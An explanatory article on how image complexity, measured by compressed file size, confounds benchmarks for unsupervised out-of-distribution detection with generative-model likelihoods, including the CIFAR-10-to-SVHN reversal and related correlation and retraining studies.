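# Image complexity as a confound in unsupervised out-of-distribution detection benchmarks

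## How unsupervised out-of-distribution detection is tested

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognizing inputs that come from a different source than a machine-learning model's training data. Researchers who work on images usually test it with two public datasets. They train a model on one and check whether a detector can pick out images from the other. Two datasets rarely differ only in subject matter, and one may hold busy photographs while the other holds plain ones. This difference in complexity, which researchers commonly estimate from each image's compressed file size, can raise or lower a detector's score regardless of what the detector has learned about novelty. Image complexity is therefore a confound, because it changes along with the source of the images and the score does not separate the two.

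### What the detector is for

A classifier with ten classes assigns every image to one of them, often with high confidence, even when the image belongs to none. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) traces this problem to the closed-set assumption that test data come from the same distribution as training data. To guard against it, an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector gives each image an OOD score. If the score passes a threshold, the system can decline to answer or refer the image to a person. Images from the same source as the training data are in-distribution (ID), and the detector should accept them.

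An unsupervised detector has no class labels for its training images and no examples of OOD images. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) calls this setting fully unsupervised and also avoids tuning any of its detector's parameters on OOD data.

With example anomalies, one could train a classifier to tell them from normal images, but someone would have to specify the anomalies in advance. In *WAIC, but Why?*, Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018) call this a severe flaw when anomalies are rare, as with medical seizures, or when an adversary chooses them. Training on class labels has a subtler problem. Choi and colleagues imagine a classifier that solves its task perfectly using only the first pixel of each image. It would stay confident on any collection of images with the same first-pixel statistics.

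Salehi and colleagues explain that in the neighboring field of anomaly detection, "unsupervised" means the training data may contain a few unmarked anomalies. OOD benchmarks instead start from a clean training set.

One way to detect out-of-distribution inputs without labels or example anomalies is to fit a probability density to the training inputs and reject any input whose density is low. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) credits the idea to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop. According to *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019), the method long seemed unattainable for images because no model fit such complicated data well enough. Deep generative models fit images well enough to make it seem feasible.

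### Generative models and their likelihoods

A generative model learns to produce new images that resemble its training set. Several families of generative models can also assign an existing image a probability or density, which is called the image's likelihood under the model.

Autoregressive models, such as PixelCNN and its successor PixelCNN++, build an image one value at a time, with each value depending on the ones before it. Multiplying the conditional probabilities of all the values gives the exact likelihood of the image.

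A normalizing flow is a chain of invertible steps, f, that turns an image x into a vector z = f(x) of the same size. The vector has a simple known density, usually a Gaussian, so the likelihood of the image is again exact:

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The last term accounts for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. Glow is the usual example. Continuous flows replace the chain of steps with a differential equation, and the determinant with an integral along its path. Flow matching is a recent way to train them.

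A variational autoencoder (VAE) encodes an image as a set of hidden variables and decodes them back into an image. Calculating the exact likelihood of an image would mean averaging over all settings of those variables, which takes too much computation, so researchers use a lower bound on the log-likelihood to train the model and score images.

Researchers train a diffusion model by adding Gaussian noise to images in many small steps and teaching a network to remove it. The trained network generates new images by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. *EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the training objective derives from a variational lower bound, so the likelihood that researchers usually take from a diffusion model is also a bound.

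Nalisnick and colleagues left generative adversarial networks, the other well-known family, out of their comparison because the likelihood of these models can't be readily evaluated.

### Log-likelihood and bits per dimension

Images in these tests are commonly 32 by 32 pixels with three color channels, or 3,072 values each. The product of 3,072 probabilities is too small to handle conveniently, so researchers work with its logarithm, the log-likelihood.

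For flows, the quantity inside the logarithm is a density, which can exceed 1 and gives a probability only when integrated over a region. Adding a little random noise to the pixel values during training brings the density closer to a probability. Nalisnick and colleagues call the logarithm of either one a "log-likelihood", even when the image is nothing like the training data, and other papers generally do too.

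Dividing the negative base-2 log-likelihood by the number of values d gives bits per dimension:

bits per dimension = −log₂ p(x) / d

An image at 3 bits per dimension would take 3 × 3,072 = 9,216 bits to store under an ideal code built from the model, compared with 24,576 bits for the raw 8-bit values. Fewer bits mean higher likelihood, so Bishop's proposal amounts to using bits per dimension as the OOD score and flagging the images with the highest scores.

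### Scoring a detector with AUROC

The standard summary of a detector's performance is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, and the area under it is the probability that a random OOD image gets a higher OOD score than a random ID image.

Suppose that two ID images score 2.0 and 3.5 bits per dimension, and two OOD images score 3.0 and 4.0. There are four ways to pair an OOD image with an ID image:

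- 3.0 against 2.0: the OOD image scores higher.
- 3.0 against 3.5: the ID image scores higher.
- 4.0 against 2.0: the OOD image scores higher.
- 4.0 against 3.5: the OOD image scores higher.

The OOD image has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Negating every score reverses each comparison, which leaves the OOD image higher in one pair and gives an AUROC of 0.25. In general, negating the scores turns an AUROC of a into 1 − a. (A tie counts as half a pair both before and after.) An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and a value near 0 means that the score separates the two groups almost perfectly, but in the wrong direction.

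AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, which makes methods easy to compare. A detector in use needs a single threshold, so some papers also report the false positive rate at a fixed true positive rate, usually 95%.

### Datasets and benchmark pairs

Most of the evidence comes from a small stock of datasets.

| Dataset | What the images look like | Original size in pixels |
|---|---|---|
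| CIFAR-10 | Color photographs of animals and vehicles, such as frogs, horses, ships and trucks, in 10 classes | 32 × 32 |
| CIFAR-100 | Color photographs in the same style, in 100 classes | 32 × 32 |
| SVHN | Color close-ups of house numbers from Google Street View | 32 × 32 |
| CelebA | Color portraits of celebrities, with the faces aligned | 178 × 218 |
| TinyImageNet | Color photographs of 200 kinds of object, often with detailed backgrounds | 64 × 64 |
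| LSUN | Color photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and kitchens | Larger; testers crop or shrink to 32 × 32 |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits in grayscale on empty black | 28 × 28 |
| FashionMNIST | Single items of clothing in grayscale on empty black | 28 × 28 |
| Omniglot | Handwritten characters in grayscale on empty black, 1,623 different ones | 105 × 105 |

A benchmark pair consists of one ID dataset and one OOD dataset, written in that order, as in CIFAR-10 to SVHN. The tester trains a model on the training portion of the ID dataset, scores held-out test images from both datasets, and computes the AUROC. Many papers report the average AUROC over several pairs. The main benchmark of Javid and colleagues uses each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA as ID data against the other three, which gives 12 pairs.

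AUROC can depend on whether the ID images come from the training set or the test set. Serrà and colleagues used training images. As a check, they treated CIFAR-10 test images as OOD, and Glow's likelihood gave an AUROC of 0.564, where the ideal is 0.5. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD dataset, the AUROC was 0.582. Most of that small margin over chance may therefore reflect the difference between images Glow had trained on and images it had not.

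Differences in image size can also distort the results. The model needs inputs of one shape, so Serrà and colleagues resized everything to 32 by 32 and copied the single channel of grayscale images three times. Enlarging small images makes them blurry, and a detector can then succeed by detecting blur. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) cites an example from the developers of DiffPath, a diffusion-based detector. On CIFAR-10 against CelebA, its AUROC was 0.999 when they enlarged the lower-resolution images and 0.502 when they shrank the higher-resolution ones instead.

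The OOD dataset can also overlap in content with the in-distribution dataset. CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet share some kinds of animals and vehicles with CIFAR-10, so Serrà and colleagues caution that they are not entirely OOD in meaning. Researchers call such closely related pairs near-OOD. A semantic shift is a change in what the images show, as opposed to a change in style, texture or processing. Going from CIFAR-10 to SVHN involves both kinds of change, and it ought to be easy to detect because people can readily tell SVHN's house numbers from CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles.

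### The reversal on CIFAR-10 to SVHN

In October 2018 two groups of researchers, one at DeepMind and one at Google, independently reported that models trained on CIFAR-10 assigned higher likelihood to house numbers from SVHN than to CIFAR-10 test images, although the two datasets are easy to tell apart. Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured an average of 3.464 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images and 2.389 on SVHN, where fewer bits mean higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 values, so an ideal code built from the model would need about 10,600 bits for an average CIFAR-10 test image and about 7,300 for an average SVHN image.

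Nalisnick and colleagues plotted the full distributions to check whether a few unusual images had distorted the averages, and found the whole SVHN distribution shifted toward higher likelihood. The same happened with PixelCNN and a VAE. SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped, and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models barely changed the result. Glow also assigned higher likelihood to the OOD images when it was trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST, trained on CelebA and tested on SVHN, or trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and tested on SVHN or either CIFAR dataset.

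Choi and colleagues found that Glow's likelihood failed to detect SVHN images as OOD when the model was trained on CIFAR-10. The AUROC was 0.075, which means that the SVHN house number received a higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 image in more than nine pairs out of ten. The same score reached an AUROC of 0.938 when the OOD images came from a shrunken ImageNet, so someone who had tested only that pair would have concluded that the method worked.

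In a follow-up paper, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) stress that samples from the CIFAR-10 model never look like the house numbers in SVHN, even though the model assigns those images high likelihood.

Later work has closely reproduced the reversal. Serrà and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.083 with both Glow and PixelCNN++, and Bomatter and colleagues measured 0.105 with flow-matching models in 2026. *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) describes the same reversal in another likelihood-based model. Results on these benchmarks usually agree less. On CIFAR-10 to CelebA, Choi and colleagues reported a likelihood AUROC of 0.756, Serrà and colleagues 0.621 with Glow, and Bomatter and colleagues 0.496.

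Diffusion models are a partial exception. Shoushtari and colleagues list an AUROC of 0.545 for diffusion likelihood on CIFAR-10 to SVHN, which is not reversed but is too close to chance to be of much use. Javid and colleagues give an identical row of likelihood results, so the two papers probably report the same measurements.

Reversing the other models' scores would turn 0.105 into 0.895, but the same change can make detection worse on another pair. When Bomatter and colleagues trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, likelihood had an AUROC of 0.980, which reversal would lower to 0.020. Choosing the right direction takes knowledge of the OOD data, which an unsupervised detector does not have. In all four of their pairs that involve SVHN, the SVHN images usually had the higher likelihood, whether or not the model had trained on them. Likelihood scored 0.105 and 0.179 when SVHN was the OOD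 dataset and the training sets were CIFAR-10 and CelebA, respectively, and 0.980 and 0.999 when SVHN was the training set.

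## Measuring image complexity by compressed size

SVHN images may get high likelihoods because they look plainer than CIFAR-10's photographs. To test this, researchers need a measure of complexity that doesn't come from the model under test, and they usually use compressed file size.

### Kolmogorov complexity and its upper bounds

This measure is based on the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string of bits x, which is the length of the shortest program that prints x and stops. A program for a plain blue image can be very short because it only has to repeat one color, while a program for random noise has to contain more or less the whole image. Changing the programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant that doesn't depend on x, since an interpreter of fixed length can translate between the two languages.

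No program can compute K(x) for every x. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) gives a short proof modeled on Berry's paradox, the puzzle of "the smallest number not definable in under sixty letters", a phrase that defines the number in under sixty letters. Suppose some program could compute K. A second program could then go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity is at least N bits. Writing down N takes very few bits, so for a large enough N the second program is shorter than N bits. This is a contradiction, because no program shorter than N bits can print that string.

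Upper bounds are easier to find, because K(x) is no greater than the length of any program that prints x. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) describes improving the bound systematically by running every candidate program for a limited time, noting the shortest one that prints x, then raising the limit and repeating. The bound eventually reaches K(x), but *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that there is no general way to certify that a description is the shortest.

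A losslessly compressed file provides an upper bound without any search. "Lossless" means that decompression restores every pixel exactly, so the decompressor and the file together make up a program that prints the image:

K(x) ≤ |C(x)| + c

Here |C(x)| is the length of the compressed file in bits and c is the length of the decompressor. For a 32 by 32 image the decompressor can be much longer than the file, which makes the bound loose. But c is the same for every image in a given format, so it cancels when researchers compare two of them.

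Compressed size can overstate complexity more for some images than for others. For example, a few lines of code can generate an image of random-looking noise. The image's Kolmogorov complexity is therefore low, but an ordinary compressor finds no pattern in it and produces a large file.

### From file size to bits per dimension

Serrà and colleagues divide the compressed length by the number of pixel values, d, to get bits per dimension, the same unit as for likelihood:

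L(x) = |C(x)| / d

*MOOD* (Lin, Dutta Roy and Li, 2021) reports an average PNG size of 2,271 bytes for CIFAR-10 test images. That is 18,168 bits for 3,072 dimensions, or 5.91 bits per dimension. The raw images use 8 bits per dimension, and Glow's average code length on the same dataset is 3.46 bits per dimension.

If several compressors are available, the smallest result gives the tightest bound:

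L′(x) = min(L₁(x), L₂(x), …)

Serrà and colleagues tried L′, the smallest compressed size across several formats, with PNG, JPEG2000 and FLIF. A decompressor would also need to know which of the three formats was used, but two bits are enough to specify that. FLIF almost always gave the smallest file, so using L′ made no clear difference.

*Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (Osada, Takahashi and Nishide, 2024) uses the same formula with JPEG2000 but justifies it by Shannon entropy, the lowest average code length that any lossless code can achieve for a given source. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, which describes a single image, entropy describes a source of images, but both lead to the same measurement in practice.

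### What each format exploits

A PNG encoder first predicts each value from the values to its left, above it and diagonally above it, and keeps only the errors. For each row, it chooses one of five simple prediction rules, including one that makes no prediction. In a smooth sky, most errors are close to zero. The encoder then applies DEFLATE, the usual method in ZIP files, which replaces a repeated run of bytes with a reference to an earlier copy and gives common bytes shorter codes. PNG files are therefore small when an image is smooth or repeats itself exactly. PNG has no separate step for removing information shared by the red, green and blue channels.

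JPEG2000's lossless mode first converts the three color channels into one for approximate brightness and two for color differences. A wavelet transform then splits each channel into a half-size version and the detail needed to restore the full size. It repeats this split on the half-size version. Smooth areas produce detail values near zero at every scale. An arithmetic coder then encodes the result, using nearby values to estimate which symbols are likely. It can use less than one bit for a likely symbol.

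FLIF also separates brightness from color, and like PNG it predicts values from their neighbors. Its distinguishing feature is a decision tree that the encoder builds for each image. The tree sorts pixels by local conditions, such as how much the surrounding pixels differ, and each group gets its own probabilities. A smooth background and a patch of grass in the same picture can then have different codes. Serrà and colleagues cite a claim on FLIF's website that its files are up to 53% smaller than JPEG2000's.

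Ordinary JPEG discards information. The encoder separates brightness from color and usually halves the width and height of the two color channels (chroma subsampling). It cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values and describes each block as a mixture of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine ripples. It then divides the strength of each pattern by a step size, which depends on the quality setting, and rounds the result to a whole number. The steps are generally larger for fine ripples, so many of their strengths round to zero, and long runs of zeros take little space.

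### Why JPEG size is only a ranking proxy

Because of the rounding, different images can produce the same JPEG file. The file doesn't identify the exact image, so its length is neither a code length for that image nor an upper bound on the image's Kolmogorov complexity. For example, if the lowest bit of every value in a smooth 32 by 32 color image is replaced with a random bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, a lossless file needs about 384 bytes on average to record the 3,072 random bits, while JPEG at a low quality setting rounds most of them away.

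JPEG size can still put images in a sensible order. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (Lu, Hao and Chen, 2026) uses only this order, comparing images' ranks by JPEG length with their ranks by the density that several models assign.

However, the ranking of images by compressed size can depend on the encoder's settings. An image with faint grain all over may produce a larger file than one with a few sharp edges at high quality, but at low quality the grain disappears while the edges remain. Chroma subsampling reduces a 32 by 32 color image from 3,072 values to 1,536 before any further compression, which mostly reduces the file size of colorful images. In a grayscale image copied into three channels, the chroma channels are constant and already take up almost no space.

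### The bit ratio

A simple way to summarize a benchmark pair is the mean compressed size of the OOD dataset divided by that of the ID dataset. Here it is called the bit ratio, which is not an established term. A value below 1 means the OOD images are simpler on average. *Resultant* (2024) uses the difference between the two means instead.

Lin and colleagues report mean PNG sizes for 12 datasets, all at 32 by 32 pixels with three channels. The last two columns below are calculated from those sizes by division.

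| Dataset | Mean PNG size (bytes) | Bits per dimension | Bit ratio with CIFAR-10 as ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 456 | 1.19 | 0.20 |
| K-MNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) | 799 | 2.08 | 0.35 |
| FashionMNIST | 917 | 2.39 | 0.40 |
| LSUN, cropped | 1,498 | 3.90 | 0.66 |
| SVHN | 1,736 | 4.52 | 0.76 |
| Textures | 2,165 | 5.64 | 0.95 |
| STL10 (photographs of objects) | 2,222 | 5.79 | 0.98 |
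| CIFAR-100 | 2,247 | 5.85 | 0.99 |
| Places365 (photographs of scenes) | 2,255 | 5.87 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,271 | 5.91 | 1.00 |
| iSUN (photographs of scenes) | 2,690 | 7.01 | 1.18 |
| LSUN, shrunk | 2,695 | 7.02 | 1.19 |

Swapping the roles of the two datasets inverts the ratio, so SVHN to CIFAR-10 has a bit ratio of 1.31.

The two LSUN rows come from the same collection of scene photographs, but the cropped version has a compressed size well below CIFAR-10's and the shrunken version has one well above it. A random 32 by 32 crop from a large photograph often shows a small patch of wall or floor, while shrinking fits the whole scene into the same number of pixels. The method of shrinking matters too. *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) reports that linear interpolation leaves severe aliasing (false jagged detail), which detectors can also use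 as a cue. Enlarging a small image makes it more compressible, because interpolated pixels are easy to predict from their neighbors.

### How headers and codecs change the ratio

Every image file has a header, which stores data such as the image's dimensions and the tables a decoder needs. Suppose the compressed pixels take an average of 1,000 bytes in the OOD dataset and 2,000 in the ID dataset, for a bit ratio of 0.50. If every file also has a 600-byte header, which is realistic for a color JPEG, the ratio becomes 1,600 / 2,600, or 0.62. A constant header always moves the ratio toward 1, but it doesn't change the difference between the means or the order of the images by size.

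Serrà and colleagues leave headers out of the compressed size. This is legitimate when all images have the same shape and format, since a decompressor could have the missing information built in. Lin and colleagues don't say whether they did the same.

*The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (Aczel, Vettor and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect of overhead on real datasets. It reports the compressed size of 19 datasets as a fraction of their raw size, using several ways of compressing them. MNIST took up 16% of its raw size and CIFAR-10 took up 70% when each was stored as one giant PNG. These figures rose to 27% and 74% as separate PNG files, and to 37% and 77% with those files in a ZIP archive. The ratio of MNIST to CIFAR-10 rose from 0.23 to 0.36 to 0.48, though the images were the same. Headers don't explain all of the first increase, because a single large file can also reuse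 patterns across images.

For separate PNG files, Aczel and colleagues' percentages work out to about 2,270 bytes per CIFAR-10 image and 1,720 per SVHN image, very close to Lin and colleagues' averages. The two papers disagree on MNIST, where Lin and colleagues' sizes give a ratio of 0.20 rather than Aczel and colleagues' 0.36. Lin and colleagues used three copies of the gray channel, whereas Aczel and colleagues apparently kept one. Copying triples the number of dimensions d but adds no information, so the bits per dimension fall.

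The compressor can matter even more. For CIFAR-10 to SVHN, the ratio in Aczel and colleagues' data is 0.76 with PNG, 0.96 with NumPy's compressed format, and 0.92 and 0.98 with the general-purpose compressors bzip2 and Zstd. NumPy's format uses DEFLATE, as PNG does, but doesn't first predict pixels from their neighbors. SVHN therefore seems to compress better under PNG mostly because of its smooth gradients, which are easy to predict but rarely repeat byte for byte. Aczel and colleagues found that the compressors ranked the 19 datasets similarly, with rank correlations of about 0.80 to 0.95, so the order of the datasets is more reliable than the size of the gaps between them.

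### What the bit ratio hides

A ratio of two means doesn't show how widely file sizes vary within each dataset or how much they overlap between datasets. Suppose every ID image compresses to about 2,000 bytes, while half of the OOD images compress to 1,000 and the other half to 3,000. The bit ratio is 1, although file size alone would identify every OOD image.

One way to measure overlap is to use L(x) itself as the OOD score, with no trained model, and compute the AUROC. Serrà and colleagues did this for PNG with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset. The AUROC for SVHN was 0.077, so the SVHN image had the larger file in only about 8% of pairs of one SVHN and one CIFAR-10 image. The sizes were nearly completely separated even though the bit ratio was 0.76. The AUROC was 0.414 for CelebA and 0.483 for CIFAR-100, so their sizes overlap heavily with those of CIFAR-10. Osada and colleagues likewise found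 that compressed size alone could not separate CIFAR-10 from CelebA.

Averages also give little information about the tails, where a detector's threshold usually lies. A few nearly blank ID images barely change the mean, but a detector that flags simple images would wrongly flag them. Complexity varies considerably within a single dataset, and Bomatter and colleagues use PNG size to study how detector scores change with complexity within CIFAR-10. A histogram of L(x) for each dataset would show the spread, the overlap and the tails, which the bit ratio omits.

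### Other measures of complexity

Lu and colleagues also use total variation, which needs no compressor. They convert the image to grayscale, average the absolute differences between horizontal neighbors, do the same for vertical neighbors, and add the two averages to get TV. Their score is

−log(1 + TV)

so a higher score means a simpler image. Total variation ignores differences in color that leave the gray level unchanged, and it can't recognize repetition. A checkerboard of single black and white pixels has the highest possible total variation, yet a two-line program can draw it and PNG compresses it very well. Total variation also depends directly on contrast: halving every pixel value halves it, even though the shapes in the picture stay the same.

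The entropy of an image's pixel histogram is another complexity measure that takes little compute. It reflects how evenly the image uses the available pixel values but not where they occur. Shuffling the pixels of a portrait would leave the histogram entropy unchanged but make the PNG file much larger.

Aczel and colleagues' main measure is the compression ratio of a whole dataset joined into one PNG. This spreads the header over thousands of images and lets PNG use some of the patterns they share to reduce the file size. The ratio doesn't depend much on the number of images, since removing a random fifth of MNIST cuts the compressed size by about a fifth. But it is one number per dataset, so it can't score individual images or show how much they vary. PNG can also match repeated data only within a 32-kilobyte window, roughly the raw size of ten small color images, so it can miss duplicates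 further apart.

Noise is a problem for all of these measures because it scores as highly complex but depicts nothing. Aczel and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a compressor trained on each dataset might do better, even on random noise. A lossless compressor can't do better on uniform noise, though. The counting argument in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* shows that fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length have a description more than ten bits shorter, so almost every uniform noise image is incompressible.

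None of these measures captures semantic content. Turning a photograph of a truck upside down doesn't change its total variation and barely changes its PNG size, and images of a frog and a truck can compress to the same size. CIFAR-100 has many kinds of object that CIFAR-10 lacks, but the average PNG sizes of images in the two datasets differ by only 24 bytes, or about 1%.

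## How closely compressed size predicts likelihood

In several experiments, an image's PNG file size is a good predictor of the likelihood a generative model assigns to it, though the strength of the relationship depends on which images the researchers compare. A PNG encoder applies fixed rules to one image at a time, while training fits a generative model's weights to a whole set of images. File size would therefore predict likelihoods poorly if they depended mainly on what the model had learned about its training images.

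### Twelve datasets, from blank images to noise

Serrà and colleagues trained Glow and PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 and measured the likelihood of images from 12 datasets. They made two of the datasets themselves: Constant, where each image is a single random color, and Noise, where each image consists of uniformly random pixel values. The table gives the average log-likelihood per dimension under PixelCNN++, where values nearer zero mean higher likelihood.

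| Test images | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Constant | −0.25 |
| Omniglot | −0.43 |
| MNIST | −0.55 |
| FashionMNIST | −0.83 |
| SVHN | −1.19 |
| CIFAR-10 | −2.21 |
| CIFAR-100 | −2.27 |
| CelebA | −2.42 |
| FaceScrub (celebrity faces) | −2.43 |
| TinyImageNet | −2.51 |
| TrafficSign (German road signs) | −2.51 |
| Noise | −8.22 |

Blank images come first, then the three grayscale datasets, and noise comes last. CIFAR-10, the only dataset the model was trained on, is in the middle.

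Serrà and colleagues then compared each image's likelihood with its compressed size using Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. It runs from −1 (one falls steadily as the other rises) through 0 to 1. The correlation was between −0.90 and −0.96 for the models trained on CIFAR-10, with PNG, JPEG2000 and FLIF, and between −0.75 and −0.78 for those trained on FashionMNIST. A straight line therefore accounts for 81% to 92% of the variance for the CIFAR-10 models and 56% to 61% for the FashionMNIST models, which are the squares of the correlations. Serrà and colleagues suggest that replacing the likelihood with the negative of the compressed size would give almost the same result.

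These correlations pool the images from all the datasets, including the artificial extremes Noise and Constant, and this can make them stronger. In a collection that is half blank images and half noise, the correlation between size and likelihood would be close to −1 even if the two were unrelated within each half, because the blank images have small files and high likelihoods and the noise images have large files and low likelihoods. In the table, Noise lies 5.71 below the next dataset, while the other 11 datasets span only 2.26. Serrà and colleagues don't report a correlation without Noise and Constant.

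Compressed size predicts likelihood less well among datasets of similar complexity. In random pairings of TrafficSign images with CIFAR-10 training images, the TrafficSign image had the larger PNG file in only 36% of pairs, but PixelCNN++ gave it the lower likelihood in 60%. CelebA images also tend to have smaller files than CIFAR-10 images, but they had the lower likelihood in 62% of pairs. Likelihood must therefore also depend on something that PNG size doesn't measure. The reason may simply be that the model was trained on CIFAR-10 and not on faces or road signs.

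### Ranking images within one dataset

When all the images come from one dataset, differences between datasets can't inflate the correlation. Lu and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by the density that each of several networks assigns to them, and also by simplicity, counting smaller files as simpler. They compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is Pearson's correlation computed on ranks. A positive value means that simpler images tend to get higher density.

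Two of their networks, PixelCNN++ and iGPT, are autoregressive and so provide a likelihood directly. A third is a diffusion model from Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, which had trained on ImageNet photographs at 64 by 64 pixels. I-JEPA and DINOv2 are not generative models at all. They learn to turn images into lists of features for use in other tasks, and have no built-in likelihood. For these networks, Lu and colleagues constructed an estimate that resembles the formula for a normalizing flow:

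log p(x) ≈ log p₀(f(x)) + Σ log σᵢ

Here f(x) is the feature vector, p₀ is a simple reference density such as a Gaussian, and the σᵢ are the nonzero singular values of the network's Jacobian. These values measure how much the network stretches small changes to the image in different directions. For an invertible flow, the sum equals the usual determinant term. For other networks, the result may not be a probability density, but it can still rank images.

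| Network | Correlation with JPEG simplicity | Correlation with low total variation |
|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Diffusion model | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| iGPT | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| I-JEPA | 0.58 | 0.59 |

The relationship therefore holds within a single dataset, where the images differ much less in complexity. Bomatter and colleagues also found a strong complexity bias in likelihood within CIFAR-10, using a flow-matching model and PNG size. But the strength of the relationship depends on the complexity measure. PixelCNN++ likelihoods correlate strongly with JPEG size and only moderately with total variation, while iGPT likelihoods correlate equally well with both, so one measure isn't enough to determine which network is more biased toward simple images.

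The networks' rankings also correlate with one another. The diffusion model's ranking has a correlation of 0.89 with PixelCNN++'s, higher than with either complexity measure, even though the two networks trained on different datasets. I-JEPA's ranking correlates less strongly, at 0.46 with the diffusion model's and 0.49 with iGPT's.

Guth and colleagues found a similar order among ImageNet photographs, with dense textures at the low-probability end and sparse images at the high end. Two networks they trained on separate parts of the data assigned nearly identical log-probabilities to each image. Color also matters, as grayscale photographs form a second peak at the high end of a histogram of log-probabilities for 50,000 ImageNet test images in *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026).

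### The exception of DINOv2

DINOv2's ranking of CIFAR-10 images was almost unrelated to the rankings from the diffusion model (−0.05), PixelCNN++ (−0.07) and iGPT (−0.02), but its correlation with I-JEPA's ranking was 0.42. DINOv2 agreed more with the diffusion model on ImageNet photographs, where the rankings from these two models and I-JEPA had correlations of about 0.54 to 0.57 with one another and 0.51 to 0.66 with JPEG simplicity. The captions in Lu and colleagues' paper indicate that the correlations among the models come from a subset of eagle photographs, so they may not apply to ImageNet as a whole.

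Lu and colleagues suspect that image size caused the difference. DINOv2 was trained on much larger images, so they had to enlarge the CIFAR-10 images before scoring them. But they also enlarged the images for I-JEPA and the diffusion model, whose rankings still followed complexity, so enlargement alone doesn't explain the result. They add that DINOv2's inductive bias probably plays a part. One could test the effect of enlargement by shrinking ImageNet photographs to 32 by 32 pixels, enlarging them again and checking whether DINOv2's ranking still follows their complexity.

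### Retraining on the most complex images

Agreement between models doesn't prove that they are biased. Simple images might have a higher density in the distribution that produced the training data, in which case good models should all assign them higher likelihoods. A model might also assign simple images higher likelihoods because its training set contained many of them.

To check this, Lu and colleagues trained a new model on only the 10% of CIFAR-10 training images that had the lowest density under a trained model. They then trained another on the single lowest-density image, which was the same for Glow, iGPT and PixelCNN++. The table shows how closely each new model's ranking of the test images matched the original model's. Where there are two values, they come from two widely separated points in training.

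| Model | Trained on the lowest 10% | Trained on one image | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.89, 0.84 | 0.48 |
| iGPT | 0.80, 0.94 | 0.96, 0.94 | 0.03 |
| PixelCNN++ | 0.91, 0.98 | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.02 |

After training on the lowest 10%, which contained none of the simple training images, all three models still ranked simple images above complex ones. This ranking can't come from the frequency of simple images in the training set. It is also hard to explain as an accurate estimate of the training distribution, since that distribution had changed a great deal and the rankings had hardly moved. Lu and colleagues selected the subset by the model's own density, not by file size, so "most complex" here means least likely under the first model, although the two rankings are close for PixelCNN++.

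Training on a single image gave less uniform results. Glow and iGPT largely kept their original rankings, but the correlation for PixelCNN++ fell to 0.13. PixelCNN++ now seemed to rank images by their superficial resemblance to the training image, and Lu and colleagues suspect that it had overfitted to that image's colors and textures. A trained network therefore does not always assign higher likelihood to simpler images.

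Before training, the rankings from iGPT and PixelCNN++ are unrelated to their later ones, so these models acquire the preference in training. Glow's untrained ranking already has a correlation of 0.48 with its trained one, which suggests that part of its preference comes from the architecture.

### Rectified flow and membership tests

Complexity also affects membership inference, which tests whether a particular image was in a model's training set. Researchers use it to study privacy and memorization. Rao and Moyer (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow*, studied it in rectified flow, a form of flow matching that moves between noise and images along straight lines.

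A rectified flow model receives a mixture of an image x and Gaussian noise ε:

x_t = t·x + (1 − t)·ε

The model learns to predict the direction from the noise to the image, x − ε. Because the noise averages to zero, averaging the model's predictions over many draws of noise should give roughly the original image. Rao and Moyer averaged over five draws and used the squared distance between the result and the real image as their test statistic, T(x). A model that has memorized an image should reconstruct it more accurately, so a low T(x) suggests that the image was in the training set.

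They split each dataset into a training half and a held-out half. The next table shows the Spearman correlation between T(x) and compressed size in each half, followed by the AUROC for telling the halves apart using T(x). Here an AUROC above 0.5 means that training images tend to have lower T(x).

| Dataset | Correlation, training images | Correlation, held-out images | AUROC of T(x) | AUROC of T(x) divided by JPEG size |
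|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.751 | 0.849 |
| SVHN | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.709 | 0.794 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.764 | 0.930 |

Complex images had larger errors whether or not the model had trained on them, so a simple held-out image could be mistaken for a training image, or a complex training image for a held-out one. Dividing T(x) by the image's JPEG file size in bytes corrected much of this. With a threshold that misclassified 1% of held-out images as training images, the share of training images correctly identified rose from 3% to 28% on CIFAR-10, from 2% to 16% on SVHN and from 5% to 50% on TinyImageNet.

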